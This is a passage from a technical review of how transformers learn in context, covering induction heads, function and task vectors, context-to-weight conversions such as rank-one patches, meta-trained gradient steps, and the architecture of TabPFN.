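For V = 2, this is the rule for coins of unknown bias. A network can learn this predictor as a map with about V² parameters, however many topics there are. Predicting from the training topics instead requires estimates of about TV probabilities. If the training data contain W words, the best possible learner's average excess loss from not knowing the topics exactly is approximately

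T(V − 1) / 2W

With 512 topics and 32 words, there are about 16,000 probabilities to estimate. At ten training words per probability, the excess loss is about 0.05. One-layer transformers learned the general predictor first and switched to the training topics at about the predicted amount of data. More topics delayed the switch, but any powerful enough learner must make it given enough data and training time.

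All these explanations share one feature, which is that the cost of storing tasks rises with their number while the cost of a general procedure doesn't. They differ in what the cost is:

| Source | What limits storing the tasks | Effect of much longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Reddy | time to memorise | memorisation finishes, and copying fades if its weights are penalised |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | complexity of the predictor | memorising takes over, later with more tasks |
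| Cagnetta and Christensen | data per stored parameter | the stored topics take over |
| Lu and colleagues | form of the linear layer | no takeover by an exact memorising predictor |

Changing the model's size helps to separate the effects of learning speed and limited capacity. If only learning speeds mattered, extra capacity would make a difference only by changing those speeds. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider MLPs memorised more, and interpreted this as a smaller penalty on complexity, but faster memorisation could also explain it. Extra capacity raised the threshold in Raventós and colleagues' small model but not in their main one, which suggests that capacity matters only when the model is small. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes two thresholds, the first due to learning speeds and the second probably due to limited capacity.

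## Whether the network infers task parameters or compares examples

On the strong claim, a transformer first computes task parameters from the examples and then applies them to the query. It could also make predictions without any task parameters, by comparing the query with each example and giving more weight to the labels of similar ones. Kernel regression works this way. It predicts

Σᵢ K(xᵢ, x) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

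where the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. Softmax attention has the same form if the values are the labels and K is the exponential of the attention score.

With the kernel exp(−(xᵢ − x)²/2), the context examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) get weights of 18% and 82% at x = 3, so the prediction is 2.8. At x = 9, almost all the weight falls on the second example and the prediction is 3.0, whereas ridge regression applies its slope of 8/6 and predicts 12. Distant queries therefore seem useful for telling the two methods apart.

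A network's outputs alone can't show whether it infers task parameters or compares examples, because a weighted sum of the examples' labels can also reproduce ridge regression exactly. A network might also infer the right slope but multiply it inaccurately by a query far outside the training range.

Interventions are more informative than decoding alone, since the transformers that Akyürek and colleagues probed may not have used the weights that the probes recovered. Inserting task parameters from one run into another should change the rule that the network applies in the second run, whereas comparison weights hold for only one query.

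### Preventing the comparison

In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers generalise poorly because attention makes it too easy to compare the query with the examples. They compared an ordinary eight-layer transformer with an explicit model like those in the later *Iterative Amortized Inference*. The two had about the same number of weights. In the explicit model, a four-layer transformer compresses the examples into a fixed-size vector, and a second network receives only this vector and the query, so it cannot compare the query with individual examples.

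| Task | Task parameters | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Regression (linear functions, sums of sine waves, small neural networks) | slopes, amplitudes or network weights | queries with three times the standard deviation |
| Classification (linear or neural-network boundary) | weights | queries with three times the standard deviation |
| Raven's matrices, a pattern puzzle from IQ tests | rules by which the shapes change along a row | unseen combinations of rules |
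| Alchemy, a game in which potions transform stones | rules linking potions and stones | unseen combinations of rules |
| Gene activity in real cells | the one or two genes targeted in the experiment | unseen pairs of genes |

Both models were accurate on tasks like those in training, and the ordinary transformer was slightly better. The bottleneck gave no general benefit on the shifted tests either. In regression, both models did much worse on the distant queries, and the ordinary transformer lost slightly less accuracy. Both generalised fairly well in classification and on the unseen combinations.

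The bottleneck model had usually inferred the right parameters. A linear decoder could recover them from the vector in most tasks, and extra training to make the vector encode them barely helped. When Mittal and colleagues replaced the learned second network with the true prediction function, performance on shifted tests improved greatly. For linear regression, this meant converting the vector into weights and taking their dot product with the query. The model had therefore inferred the weights but hadn't learned to multiply the query by them outside the training range. Regression on small neural networks was an exception, probably because their weights are too hard to infer from examples.

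The bottleneck model could not compare the query with the examples, yet it also failed on distant queries, so the same failure in an ordinary transformer isn't evidence that the transformer is comparing them.

On the Alchemy task, the researchers searched both models for directions in the activations where an intervention would change one part of the rules and alter the predictions accordingly. They found such directions in the bottleneck model but not in the ordinary transformer. The ordinary transformer may not have computed the rules separately, or it may have spread them over many layers and positions, where the search would miss them.

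### Both mechanisms in one small transformer

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy found both mechanisms in a single architecture. They trained two-layer transformers, with attention and an MLP in each layer, to predict the next state in sequences from K Markov chains. Each chain had ten states, and its task parameters were its 100 transition probabilities. Each state in a sequence served as the label for the one before it.

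Depending on K and the amount of training, the network's predictions matched one of four strategies. For the sequence A B A C A B A, they work as follows, leaving aside small corrections from the prior:

| Strategy | What it takes from the sequence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | frequency of each state | A 4/7, B 2/7, C 1/7 |
| 2-Gen | states that followed earlier occurrences of A | B 2/3, C 1/3 |
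| 1-Mem | frequency of each state, to identify the training chain | that chain's stored probabilities after A |
| 2-Mem | frequency of each pair of neighbours, to identify the training chain | that chain's stored probabilities after A |

Gibson, Cui and Reddy looked for the circuit behind each strategy by replacing the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the output changed.

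The 2-Gen circuit is an induction head, a pair of attention steps that finds earlier occurrences of the current item and reads what followed them. In the first layer, every position copies the preceding state into its own vector. In the second layer, the last position attends to positions where the copied state matches its own. In the example, the final A matches the second, fourth and sixth positions, which contain B, C and B. This is kernel regression with a kernel that equals 1 for identical states and 0 otherwise. The circuit computes only the current state's row of the transition probability table.

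The 2-Mem circuit works quite differently:

φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), prediction = ψ(s, φ)

The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector λ. The second layer's attention averages these vectors into a task vector φ, and the last MLP combines φ with the current state s. This computation has the same form as a conditional neural process. The encoding must be nonlinear because, if λ were a sum of one term for each state, the average would show how often each state occurred but not which states followed which.

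When the researchers took φ from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it into a run on a sequence from another, the network predicted according to the first chain's probabilities, as one would expect if it infers task parameters. But linear decoders indicated that φ encoded only the probability of each training chain, not the transition probabilities, which the network had stored in its weights.

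### Two thresholds with different causes

Every network learned 1-Gen first. With fewer than about 94 chains, it then moved to 1-Mem and gradually to 2-Mem. With more chains, it switched abruptly to 2-Gen.

The switch is surprising because an induction head needs both layers, and matching is useless until the first layer has copied the preceding states. Gibson, Cui and Reddy explain it with a simplified transformer in which weak correlations in the data push both layers toward forming an induction head. For example, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to repeat the state before the current one, which encourages attention to the preceding position. As their theory predicted, when they removed this correlation, attention to the preceding position grew with the square of training time instead of linearly.

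The threshold at about 94 chains depends on learning speed. Slowing the induction head's learning without changing the architecture roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the last MLP the identity of the current chain made memorisation faster and raised the threshold tenfold. In both cases, the network could memorise a larger number of chains before it learned the induction head.

Above this threshold, networks that had learned 2-Gen could still switch to 2-Mem with more training. The delay before the switch grew roughly in proportion to 1/(K₂ − K)², where K₂ is a second threshold at about 7,000 chains, so halving the distance to K₂ made the delay about four times longer. Beyond K₂, the network should never switch. K₂ was extrapolated, but a separate estimate based on the share of chains the network had memorised gave a similar value of about 5,000.

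Limited capacity probably causes the second threshold. In a simplified version of the 2-Mem circuit, removing a hidden layer from the final MLP lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, and widening the task vector raised it. Adding a layer to the encoder barely changed it. Identifying the chain was therefore easier than retrieving its probabilities.

### Task vectors and function vectors in language models

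Hendel and colleagues provided early evidence that language models also compute something like φ. Their experiment with a dummy query did not show whether a model relies on its task vector when the examples are also available, so they inserted the vector for one task into a prompt with examples of another. When the examples showed verbs changing to the past tense and the vector encoded the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form for 95% of verbs. When the examples gave the next letter of the alphabet and the vector encoded capitalisation, it capitalised 77% of the letters. The vectors for a given task were also similar across different sets of examples and dummy queries.

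Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this kind of information to particular attention heads. Their method had four steps:

1. Record each head's average output on prompts that demonstrate a task.
2. Run the model on prompts with shuffled labels, which no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Replace one head's output with its recorded average and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
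4. Add up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects across tasks.

The sum is the function vector. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it came from 10 of the 448 heads. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including finding antonyms and translating from English to French, for queries that the models answered correctly when given ten proper examples.

| Model | Shuffled labels, without / with vector | No examples, without / with vector |
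|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% / 90.8% | 5.5% / 57.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% / 96.5% | 8.2% / 83.8% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When prompted with "The word x means", where x stands for a word, GPT-J gave an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

A function vector doesn't contain the whole rule, since a single vector could hardly store all the word pairs needed to translate into French. The vectors stopped working when Todd and colleagues added them to late layers, which suggests that a function vector triggers a procedure in the layers that follow. Similarly, φ in the 2-Mem circuit identifies a chain whose probabilities are already in the weights.

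### Induction heads or function vector heads?

Before this work, induction heads were the leading explanation of in-context learning in language models. Olsson and colleagues had found in 2022 that induction heads emerged in small models at about the same time as the models became better at using context. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt.

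The heads with the highest scores for induction and for function vectors were mostly different, but the scores were correlated, so disabling induction heads could also remove part of the function vector mechanism. With the main function vector heads intact, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion weights reduced accuracy no more than disabling random heads did. Disabling function vector heads reduced accuracy substantially even when the main induction heads were intact. In the smallest model, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally.

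These results conflict with the earlier work partly because Olsson and colleagues used a different measure, the drop in next-token loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads affected that measure more than function vector heads did, except in the smallest models, where neither mattered much. Copying earlier phrases helps predict long texts, but it doesn't provide the French translation of a new word.

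The two mechanisms may have a common origin. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads early in training, but no induction heads started out as function vector heads. Some heads appear to combine features of both. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which the examples add 1 to every correct sum. It found heads that were structured like induction heads but carried the operation "+1" instead of copying a token, with each head contributing part of the operation. These heads were separate from the function vector heads. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads" whose outputs can be seen as function vectors. A head can find relevant examples by matching and then pass on a rule, so evidence of matching doesn't rule out a representation of the task.

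### When task vectors form and what they can carry

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, looked for task vectors in small transformers trained from scratch. In a three-layer model trained on linear functions with six inputs, replacing the examples with a task vector gave a squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing. The vectors were less distinct in deeper models and almost useless in those with eight layers, though these models still learned from examples. Yang and colleagues suggest that deeper models can approximate least squares directly and rely less on a stored encoding of the task.

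Training with a second loss, which required the model to answer a query from the vector alone, could produce strong vectors. It left ordinary accuracy about the same and improved performance on some unfamiliar prompts, particularly those in which the task changed partway through. Mittal and colleagues found no such benefit from their bottleneck, but they used different shifted tests, and their model had no access to the examples when it answered the query.

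*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, by Dong, Jiang and colleagues, gives a theoretical reason for some failures. If a task vector acts like a single example (x₁, y₁), a gradient step from zero produces a matrix W proportional to y₁x₁ᵀ, so every output of W is a multiple of y₁. Such a matrix generally can't handle a task that works in both directions, such as turning "a" into "A" and "B" into "b". If Wx = y and Wy = x, then x and y are both multiples of y₁, so y = cx for some c. Applying W twice gives c² = 1, which leaves only y = x or y = −x.

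The derivation assumes linear attention, but Llama-7B showed the expected pattern. The table gives its accuracy with ten examples and with a task vector.

| Task | One direction, examples / vector | Both directions, examples / vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 55% |
| English to French | 83% / 84% | 54% / 35% |
| Present to "-ing" form | 99% / 95% | 80% / 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% / 78% | 76% / 51% |

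In the letter task, the vector usually led to the right letter but not reliably to the right case. Antonyms were an exception, at 83% and 73%, and they naturally work in both directions; Dong and colleagues compare them to y = −x. The letter task is the clearest evidence against a single vector, because the examples alone gave perfect accuracy. For English and French, the examples also worked poorly in both directions, so the vector isn't the only problem.

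The information might instead be spread over many places in the network. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, write the output of an attention head as

u = wu′ + b

where u′ is what the head would output if it ignored the examples, w is the share of its attention that goes to other tokens, and b is the contribution from the examples. This equation holds for any attention pattern, including one that compares the query with each example. But in that case w and b would change from query to query. The informative result is that they were fairly stable across queries from the same task.

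Xiong and colleagues therefore averaged w and b over several queries and used the averages in prompts without examples. Across four models and eight tasks, including mathematics problems, this worked better overall than fixed vectors. The few layers and positions that mattered most differed between tasks, which helps explain why a vector taken from one fixed place often fails. These results support the idea that the network forms task information that is independent of the query, but richer than a single vector. The effect of w still depends on the query, because w multiplies u′.

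Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, searched for a small set of directions in a model's activations that represents the task. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with examples of factual relations, such as countries and their capitals. Corrupting the examples, for instance by shuffling their labels, lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 40.0%. Restoring 73 of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 30 from a run with intact examples raised accuracy to 60.5%, while restoring all the other dimensions had no effect. Swapping these dimensions between prompts for different relations changed the answer to fit the other relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for random directions.

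This is weaker evidence for the strong claim than Hendel and colleagues' experiment provides. The restored activations came from a run with the same query, at a layer close to the output, so they could encode part of the answer as well as the task. Tang and colleagues say their results don't show that the whole circuit is low-dimensional.

### Which tasks support the strong claim

In language models, the best evidence that the network infers the task comes from simple word tasks with a single consistent rule. A vector computed from examples, without the real query, makes the model perform the task in a prompt that has no examples, and can override examples of a different task. But the models learned to translate and form plurals during training, so the vector may only select one of these skills. Both here and in transformers trained on a few Markov chains, the network infers which task it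 faces, and its weights supply the rule.

The evidence that the network infers task parameters is weaker when the content of the task has to come from the context. Transformers trained on many Markov chains compared states instead of computing a task vector. In linear regression, usable task vectors appeared in shallow models but not reliably in deeper ones. Single task vectors also failed on two-way mappings and on the unrelated word pairings that Jhingran tested.

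A transformer may still be able to infer the parameters of a new task. Gibson, Cui and Reddy also trained their simplified 2-Mem circuit, which cannot match states, on many chains. When φ had about 100 numbers or more, enough for every transition probability, the circuit predicted new chains nearly as well as the 2-Gen strategy. A full transformer whose second layer had to attend evenly to all positions could also generalise, provided its residual stream was about as wide. The standard transformer had only 64 numbers in its residual stream, so it may have relied on matching partly because it lacked space to represent a new chain in full.

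## Rewriting a context as a change of weights

In one layer of linear attention, comparing the query with each example is the same calculation as applying a stored weight to the query. In the running example, both multiply the query by 8, the sum of the value-key products. This sum is the same for every query, so the context has in effect set a weight to 8. The equivalence fails for softmax attention because the exponential of a key-query product doesn't split into one factor for the key and one for the query.

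Several researchers have tried to extend the idea to whole transformers. The main question is whether one change of weights can work for every query, as the 8 does, or each query needs its own.

### Fast weight programmers

In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber designed networks that change weights in this way. At each step, a slow network trained by gradient descent produces two vectors and adds their outer product, a matrix, to the weights of a fast network. According to *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021), earlier researchers had proposed weights that vary with the input, but none had built a network that learned by gradient descent to compute the changes. The paper also shows that linear attention, apart from normalisation, is such a system, with the values and keys as the two vectors.

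Conventional recurrent networks carry a vector from one step to the next, whereas these fast weight programmers carry a matrix. Irie and Gershman point out that many recently proposed sequence models are fast weight programmers that differ only in how they update the matrix.

Simply adding products works badly when keys overlap. If the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their values are 2 and 3, the fast weights are (2, 3), and multiplying them by either key returns its value. But a third key in two dimensions must overlap with at least one of the others, so looking it up also returns part of the value of each key it overlaps with. A layer can therefore store at most as many keys without interference as the keys have dimensions. In the running example, where keys have one dimension, looking up the label at x = 1 returns 8 instead of 2.

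Schlag and colleagues propose a different update, the delta rule, which first looks up the value already stored for a key and then corrects the error:

F ← F + β(v − Fk)kᵀ

Here F holds the fast weights, and β is a learning rate between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each token. The update is a gradient step on the squared error of one example. With β fixed at 0.1, the first example of the running context raises F from 0 to 0.2. For the second example, at x = 2, the stored value is 0.4 and the label is 3, so F rises by 0.1 × 2.6 × 2 = 0.52 to 0.72. The prediction at x = 3 is then 2.16, whereas one gradient step on both examples together gives 2.4.

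### Making a prompt permanent

If a context amounts to a change of weights, it should be possible to make the change permanent and delete the prompt. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, found that the existing weights of linear attention generally can't absorb a prompt. Suppose the prompt contributes 8 to the sum of value-key products and a later input contributes s. In one dimension, changing the key and value weights can only multiply s by some constant c. The new weights would therefore have to satisfy

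cs = s + 8

for every s, which is impossible because s = 0 would require 0 = 8.

The solution is to add a new parameter, a bias on the sum. Setting it to 8 gives s + 8 for every later input. In a deep model, each attention layer gets its own bias, and one pass of the prompt through the model calculates them all. Models that normalise their attention need a second bias for the denominator. The method also requires that the prompt's tokens can't attend to later ones, because otherwise their keys and values would change with every new input.

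Chen and colleagues tested this on a 12-layer linear transformer. In each sequence of letters, certain letters were always followed by the same letter, and the model could learn these pairs only from their earlier occurrences. The model predicted the second letter of these pairs correctly 99.95% of the time with the prompt, 2.23% without it, and 99.95% with the biases in place of the prompt.

The conversion is only approximate for softmax attention. In GPT-2, deleting the prompt changed the model's output scores by 16.56%, and adding the biases reduced the difference to 9.17%. In one example, the prompt gave Bill Gates's birthplace, and the input was "He is the CEO of". With the prompt deleted, the model with biases continued with Microsoft, while the original model named a cryptocurrency exchange.

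### A rank-one change to the MLP

Dherin and colleagues obtain an exact result for softmax attention by changing the MLP instead and considering one query at a time. Let a be the attention layer's output at the query without the context, and c its output with the context. The MLP first multiplies this vector by a matrix W. To reproduce the effect of the context without the context itself, a change ΔW must satisfy

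(W + ΔW)a = Wc

One solution is

ΔW = W(c − a)aᵀ / |a|²

Since aᵀa = |a|², multiplying ΔW by a gives W(c − a), which is exactly the missing part. The rest of the MLP then receives the same input as before, so it produces the same output. The formula requires only that a isn't zero.

Every row of ΔW is a multiple of aᵀ, so the matrix has rank one and has no effect on vectors perpendicular to a. Other matrices would also work, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries, because each row must have a particular dot product with a, and the shortest vector with a given dot product is a multiple of a.

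For example, let W be the identity matrix, a = (1, 0) and c = (2, 1). The difference c − a is (1, 1), and with a semicolon separating the rows,

ΔW = [1, 0; 1, 0], W + ΔW = [2, 0; 1, 1]

The new matrix sends (1, 0) to (2, 1), as required, and leaves (0, 1) where it was.

In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, so the block needs a second change, which adds c − a to its final bias. Dherin and colleagues compare this addition to task vectors. For a stack of blocks, they apply the result one block at a time. Once patched, the first block passes the same vector to the second block as the original did, so the same argument applies to the second block, and so on.

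The model never computes the weight change ΔW. Finding it takes one run with the context and one without, which is why Dherin and colleagues call the change implicit. They describe a computation that would give the same output as the network's but through different steps.

### Tests and extensions

Dherin and colleagues checked the formulas on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear functions of two inputs. The patched blocks without context matched the outputs of the original blocks with context to about 10⁻⁶. Because the equality is a theorem, this shows only that rounding errors stay small.

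One experiment tracked the implied change in a one-layer transformer's MLP weights as the context grew. It compared this with fine-tuning the same weights on the same examples, one at a time. The test loss fell similarly in both cases, and the two weight changes pointed in similar directions.

In another experiment, Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent layer. With attention, each additional example changed the implied weights less than the one before, and the changes approached zero. With the recurrent layer, the changes were unstable and didn't converge. They suggest that this explains why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. But by their formula, the change in implied weights from one example to the next depends only on how much the product of W and the layer's output changes. The result therefore restates that the recurrent layer's output is unstable,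 but doesn't explain why.

Two other papers extend the theorem to more realistic architectures. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers every position in the sequence, later blocks, and the usual placement of layer normalisation, which rescales vectors before attention and before the MLP. Each position has its own weight change. The paper's formulas closely predicted the outputs of a five-layer transformer.

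*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) considers language models such as Google's Gemma, which have no bias to absorb the change in the residual stream. A Gemma block multiplies each entry of the MLP's output by its own trained scale factor. The patch adjusts these factors and makes rank-one changes to two input matrices. It fails if an entry of the MLP's output is zero before scaling, because no scale factor can then produce the required change.

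Goldwaser and colleagues tested their patches on Gemma 3 with a prompt that asked for a weather forecast for Mars from an annoyed robot. They recalculated the patch for each new token so that it encoded the tokens generated so far as well as the prompt. With 32-bit numbers, the patched model without the prompt always chose the same token as the original model with the prompt. With less precise 16-bit numbers, the two agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a numerically more stable version of the patch raised this to 100%. The method also worked with an image in the context and on Falcon, another language model.

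These results depend on two general conditions. It must be possible to compensate for any change in the MLP's input by changing parameters, and to add any vector to its output in the same way. Llama, Mistral and most other common designs meet both conditions. A block that normalises its output to a fixed length without a trained scale fails the second, because no change of parameters could alter the output's length.

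### How much does the identity explain?

The patch depends on the query, unlike the 8 in linear attention. Suppose W is the identity and the context shifts the attention output by (1, 1) for every query. The table shows the shift that the patch for a = (1, 0) gives other queries. The single matrix that best fits all three queries by least squares has 2/3 in every entry, and the last column shows the shift it gives.

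| Output without context | Shift needed | Patch for (1, 0) | Best single matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2/3, 2/3) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2/3, 2/3) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (4/3, 4/3) |

No matrix gives the right shift for all three, because a matrix's effect on (1, 1) is always the sum of its effects on (1, 0) and (0, 1). So even a context that has the same simple effect on every query may not correspond to a single change of W.

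Dherin and colleagues solve a different problem from Chen and colleagues. Their rank-one patch has to work for only a single later input, whereas Chen and colleagues required one set of parameters for all later inputs. Dherin and colleagues present their theorem as a counterpoint because the MLP can absorb a context exactly while the attention weights can't, but they acknowledge that, in general, no single fixed update represents the context exactly.

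They reply that a fixed update can still be a good approximation. For a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, they calculated the exact patches for up to 100 queries, fitted a single matrix to them by least squares (as in the last column of the table), and tested it on 100 new queries. When the matrix was fitted to only a few queries, it worked much better on those than on new ones. As the number grew, the gap narrowed and the matrix's accuracy approached that of the model with the full context. This is better evidence for the strong claim than the theorem is, because the fitted matrix doesn't depend on the query, but it comes from a very simple task. Goldwaser and colleagues cite work by Mazzawi and colleagues that combines patches into reusable ones for complex prompts in language models.

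A second objection is that the theorem has nothing to do with learning. For any non-zero a, a rank-one change to W can make it map a to the output it previously gave for any other vector. In Innocenti and Achour's version, the patched block even reproduces the output at an earlier example's position, though it receives only the query. The theorem therefore holds equally for a network with random weights, which learns nothing from its context, and for prompts that contain no examples. Dherin and colleagues concede both points. Goldwaser and colleagues also caution that the equivalence doesn't show that a transformer carries out this learning algorithm.

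Dherin and colleagues also describe the growth of the patch as gradient descent. If the examples arrive one at a time, the implied weights move from W₀ to W₁, W₂ and so on. Each move G is a gradient step of size h on the loss

L(W) = −trace(GᵀW) / h

The trace here is the sum of the products of matching entries. Such losses can be written for any sequence of matrices, as the paper acknowledges. If a single weight went from 1 to 1.5 and back to 1, with h = 1, the two losses would be −0.5w and 0.5w. Neither has a minimum, and together they don't define any task that the weight is learning.

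Their reply is that the content lies in the particular form of G, which measures how much the next token changes the attention output and is zero if it changes nothing. They also show that, for suitable weights in linear attention, the patch performs the gradient step on squared error that von Oswald and colleagues constructed. In the running example, take W = [0, −1], where the 0 is the starting slope, and a step size of 0.1. The query's token is (3, 0), and the context changes the attention output from (3, 0) to (1.5, −2.4). The formula then gives

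ΔW = 2.4 × (3, 0) / 9 = (0.8, 0)

The slope rises from 0 to 0.8, exactly as in one gradient step, and the prediction is 2.4. This patch is the same for every query when there is only one input. With several inputs, the smallest patch contains only the part of the gradient step that points along the query, so it varies with the query, although the full step would work for all queries.

This example shows that the implied weight change can be a recognisable learning step, but only for chosen weights. For softmax attention, the reply depends on the comparison with fine-tuning, which used a one-layer model and a task with two inputs.

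### Attention as a hypernetwork

Multi-head attention can also be written as a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, regroup its output at position t as

Σⱼ ( Σₕ aₕ(t, j) Mₕ ) xⱼ

where xⱼ is the vector at position j, aₕ(t, j) is the attention that head h pays to it, and Mₕ is the product of that head's output and value matrices. The sum in brackets is a new matrix for each pair of positions. Suppose there are two heads, one of which doubles a vector while the other reverses its sign. Attention of 0.5 and 0.2 multiplies xⱼ by 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.8, while 0.2 and 0.5 multiply it by −0.1. The list of attention values across heads acts as a short code that selects an operation.

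Unlike fast weights, which are a sum over positions and act on the query, these matrices are a sum over heads and act on the vectors that the query attends to. The regrouping holds for both softmax and linear attention. It also holds for untrained weights, so we can infer as little about learning from it alone as from the rank-one theorem.

Schug and colleagues therefore tested whether trained transformers use the code to represent parts of a task. Their tasks came from fuzzy logic, in which "and" takes the smaller of two numbers, "or" takes the larger, and "not x" is 1 − x. Each task joined several "and" terms with "or", and the test tasks combined terms from training in new ways. A simple classifier could use the attention values at the query's position to identify which terms made up a new task.

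They also modified linear attention so that the generated network was nonlinear, and normalised the attention values across heads. As they held back more combinations from training, the modified model lost less accuracy on new combinations than ordinary softmax or linear attention did. The models differed little on familiar tasks. The smaller loss on new combinations supports the idea that the code helps to recombine known operations, though the nonlinear network could also have helped by representing the terms more efficiently. No model could handle combinations that included terms missing from training.

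### Training gradient steps to imitate prompts

The reverse approach starts with a real weight update and trains the model so that the update has the effect of a prompt. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2025) does this with a method based on MAML. Its inner step is one gradient step on a text, using the ordinary next-token loss. Meta-training adjusts the starting weights so that, after this step, the model answers a question as the original model would with the text in its prompt. An extra loss term preserves the model's general language ability. The gradient step doesn't depend on the question, whereas a rank-one patch does.

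The experiments used Llama 3.2 with a billion weights. One task was to answer questions about passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, and another was to predict how passages from Wikipedia continue. The table gives accuracy for models that learned from the correct answers. Models that learned from the answers the original model gave when prompted had almost the same results.

| How the model received the text | SQuAD | Wikipedia |
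|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 87.7% | 43.0% |
| One gradient step, no meta-training | 47.3% | 29.1% |
| One gradient step, all starting weights meta-trained | 58.6% | 37.2% |
| One gradient step, rank-one change to the starting weights | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| One low-rank gradient step, meta-trained | 72.0% | 38.3% |

Meta-training all the weights closed about a quarter of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting on SQuAD, and somewhat more than half on Wikipedia. Restricting the gradient step to low-rank changes helped considerably on SQuAD, perhaps because it reduced overfitting. The rank-one result in the fourth row isn't evidence for the theorem of Dherin and colleagues, because it concerns the starting weights and the gradient step that follows is unrestricted.

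Meta-training also improved performance on the "reversal curse", the tendency of models fine-tuned on "A is B" to fail at "B is A". After one step on a sentence such as "Evan Armstrong is the first person to visit Mars", the model had to complete "The first person to walk on Mars is". It still did worse than when the training sentence also put the description first.

The models used the texts, since a gradient step on an irrelevant passage lowered their accuracy. But a model meta-trained on one passage at a time couldn't retain many. With 16 SQuAD passages, its accuracy fell to 39.6%, below the 42.6% of a model without meta-training. Training with 16 passages at a time raised accuracy only to 46.6%.

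Meta-training on Wikipedia also barely helped on SQuAD, where accuracy after a gradient step was at most 48.0%, compared with 47.3% without it. The models had therefore learned to absorb a particular kind of text, not to replace prompts in general. Zhang and colleagues expect that larger and more varied training data would help.

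## Models built to learn in one forward pass

Researchers built most of the transformers described so far to study in-context learning. Other researchers meta-train networks because a learner that needs only a forward pass is useful in practice. Some of these networks take the examples as input whenever they make predictions. Others output the weights of a predictor, which then works without the examples.

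### Predicting the labels of a table

TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network for tables in which each row is an example, one column holds the labels and the others hold the inputs, or features. Noah Hollmann and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and the second version appeared in *Nature* in 2025. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, the company that now develops TabPFN, lists the largest tables that each version supports.

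| Version | Rows | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| 2 (2025) | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| 2.5 (2025) | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 million |
| 3 (May 2026) | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53–58 million |
| 3.5 (September 2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

The developers validated version 3 on a million rows only when the table had at most 200 features, and on 2,000 features only when it had at most 100,000 rows.

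Version 3 trained entirely on synthetic tables. According to *TabPFN-3*, a program generates each one roughly as follows:

1. Draw a random graph in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop.
2. For each row of the table, give random values to the nodes that have no causes.
3. Compute every other node from its causes, using randomly chosen functions and random noise.
4. Pick some nodes as features and one as the label.

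If the graph is A → B → C and the label is B, for example, the network has to infer B from its cause, A, and its effect, C. Other tables imitate data that change over time, or have test rows that lie outside the range of the labelled rows. Training covered more than 8 trillion tokens of such data.

The first TabPFN represented each row as one token. Later versions kept the features separate and alternated attention along rows and columns, which improved accuracy but became too expensive for large tables. Version 3 returned to one vector per row, using a compression method from TabICL, a rival model by Jingang Qu and colleagues. One pass has three stages:

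1. Attention within each column relates every cell to the column's other values. It works through 128 summary vectors, so the cost doesn't grow with the square of the number of rows.
2. Attention within each row condenses the features into a single vector of fixed size.
3. A transformer processes these vectors. Labelled rows attend to each other, and unlabelled rows attend only to labelled ones.

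For classification, the output is a weighted vote,

p = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ

where yᵢ has a 1 for the class of labelled row i and 0 elsewhere, and aᵢ is the attention that the unlabelled row pays to it. The last step is therefore kernel regression on learned features, and the network compares examples by design. For numerical labels, it outputs probabilities for intervals of values. The final prediction averages several passes, eight by default, over rearranged versions of the table.

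### Accuracy against tuned trees

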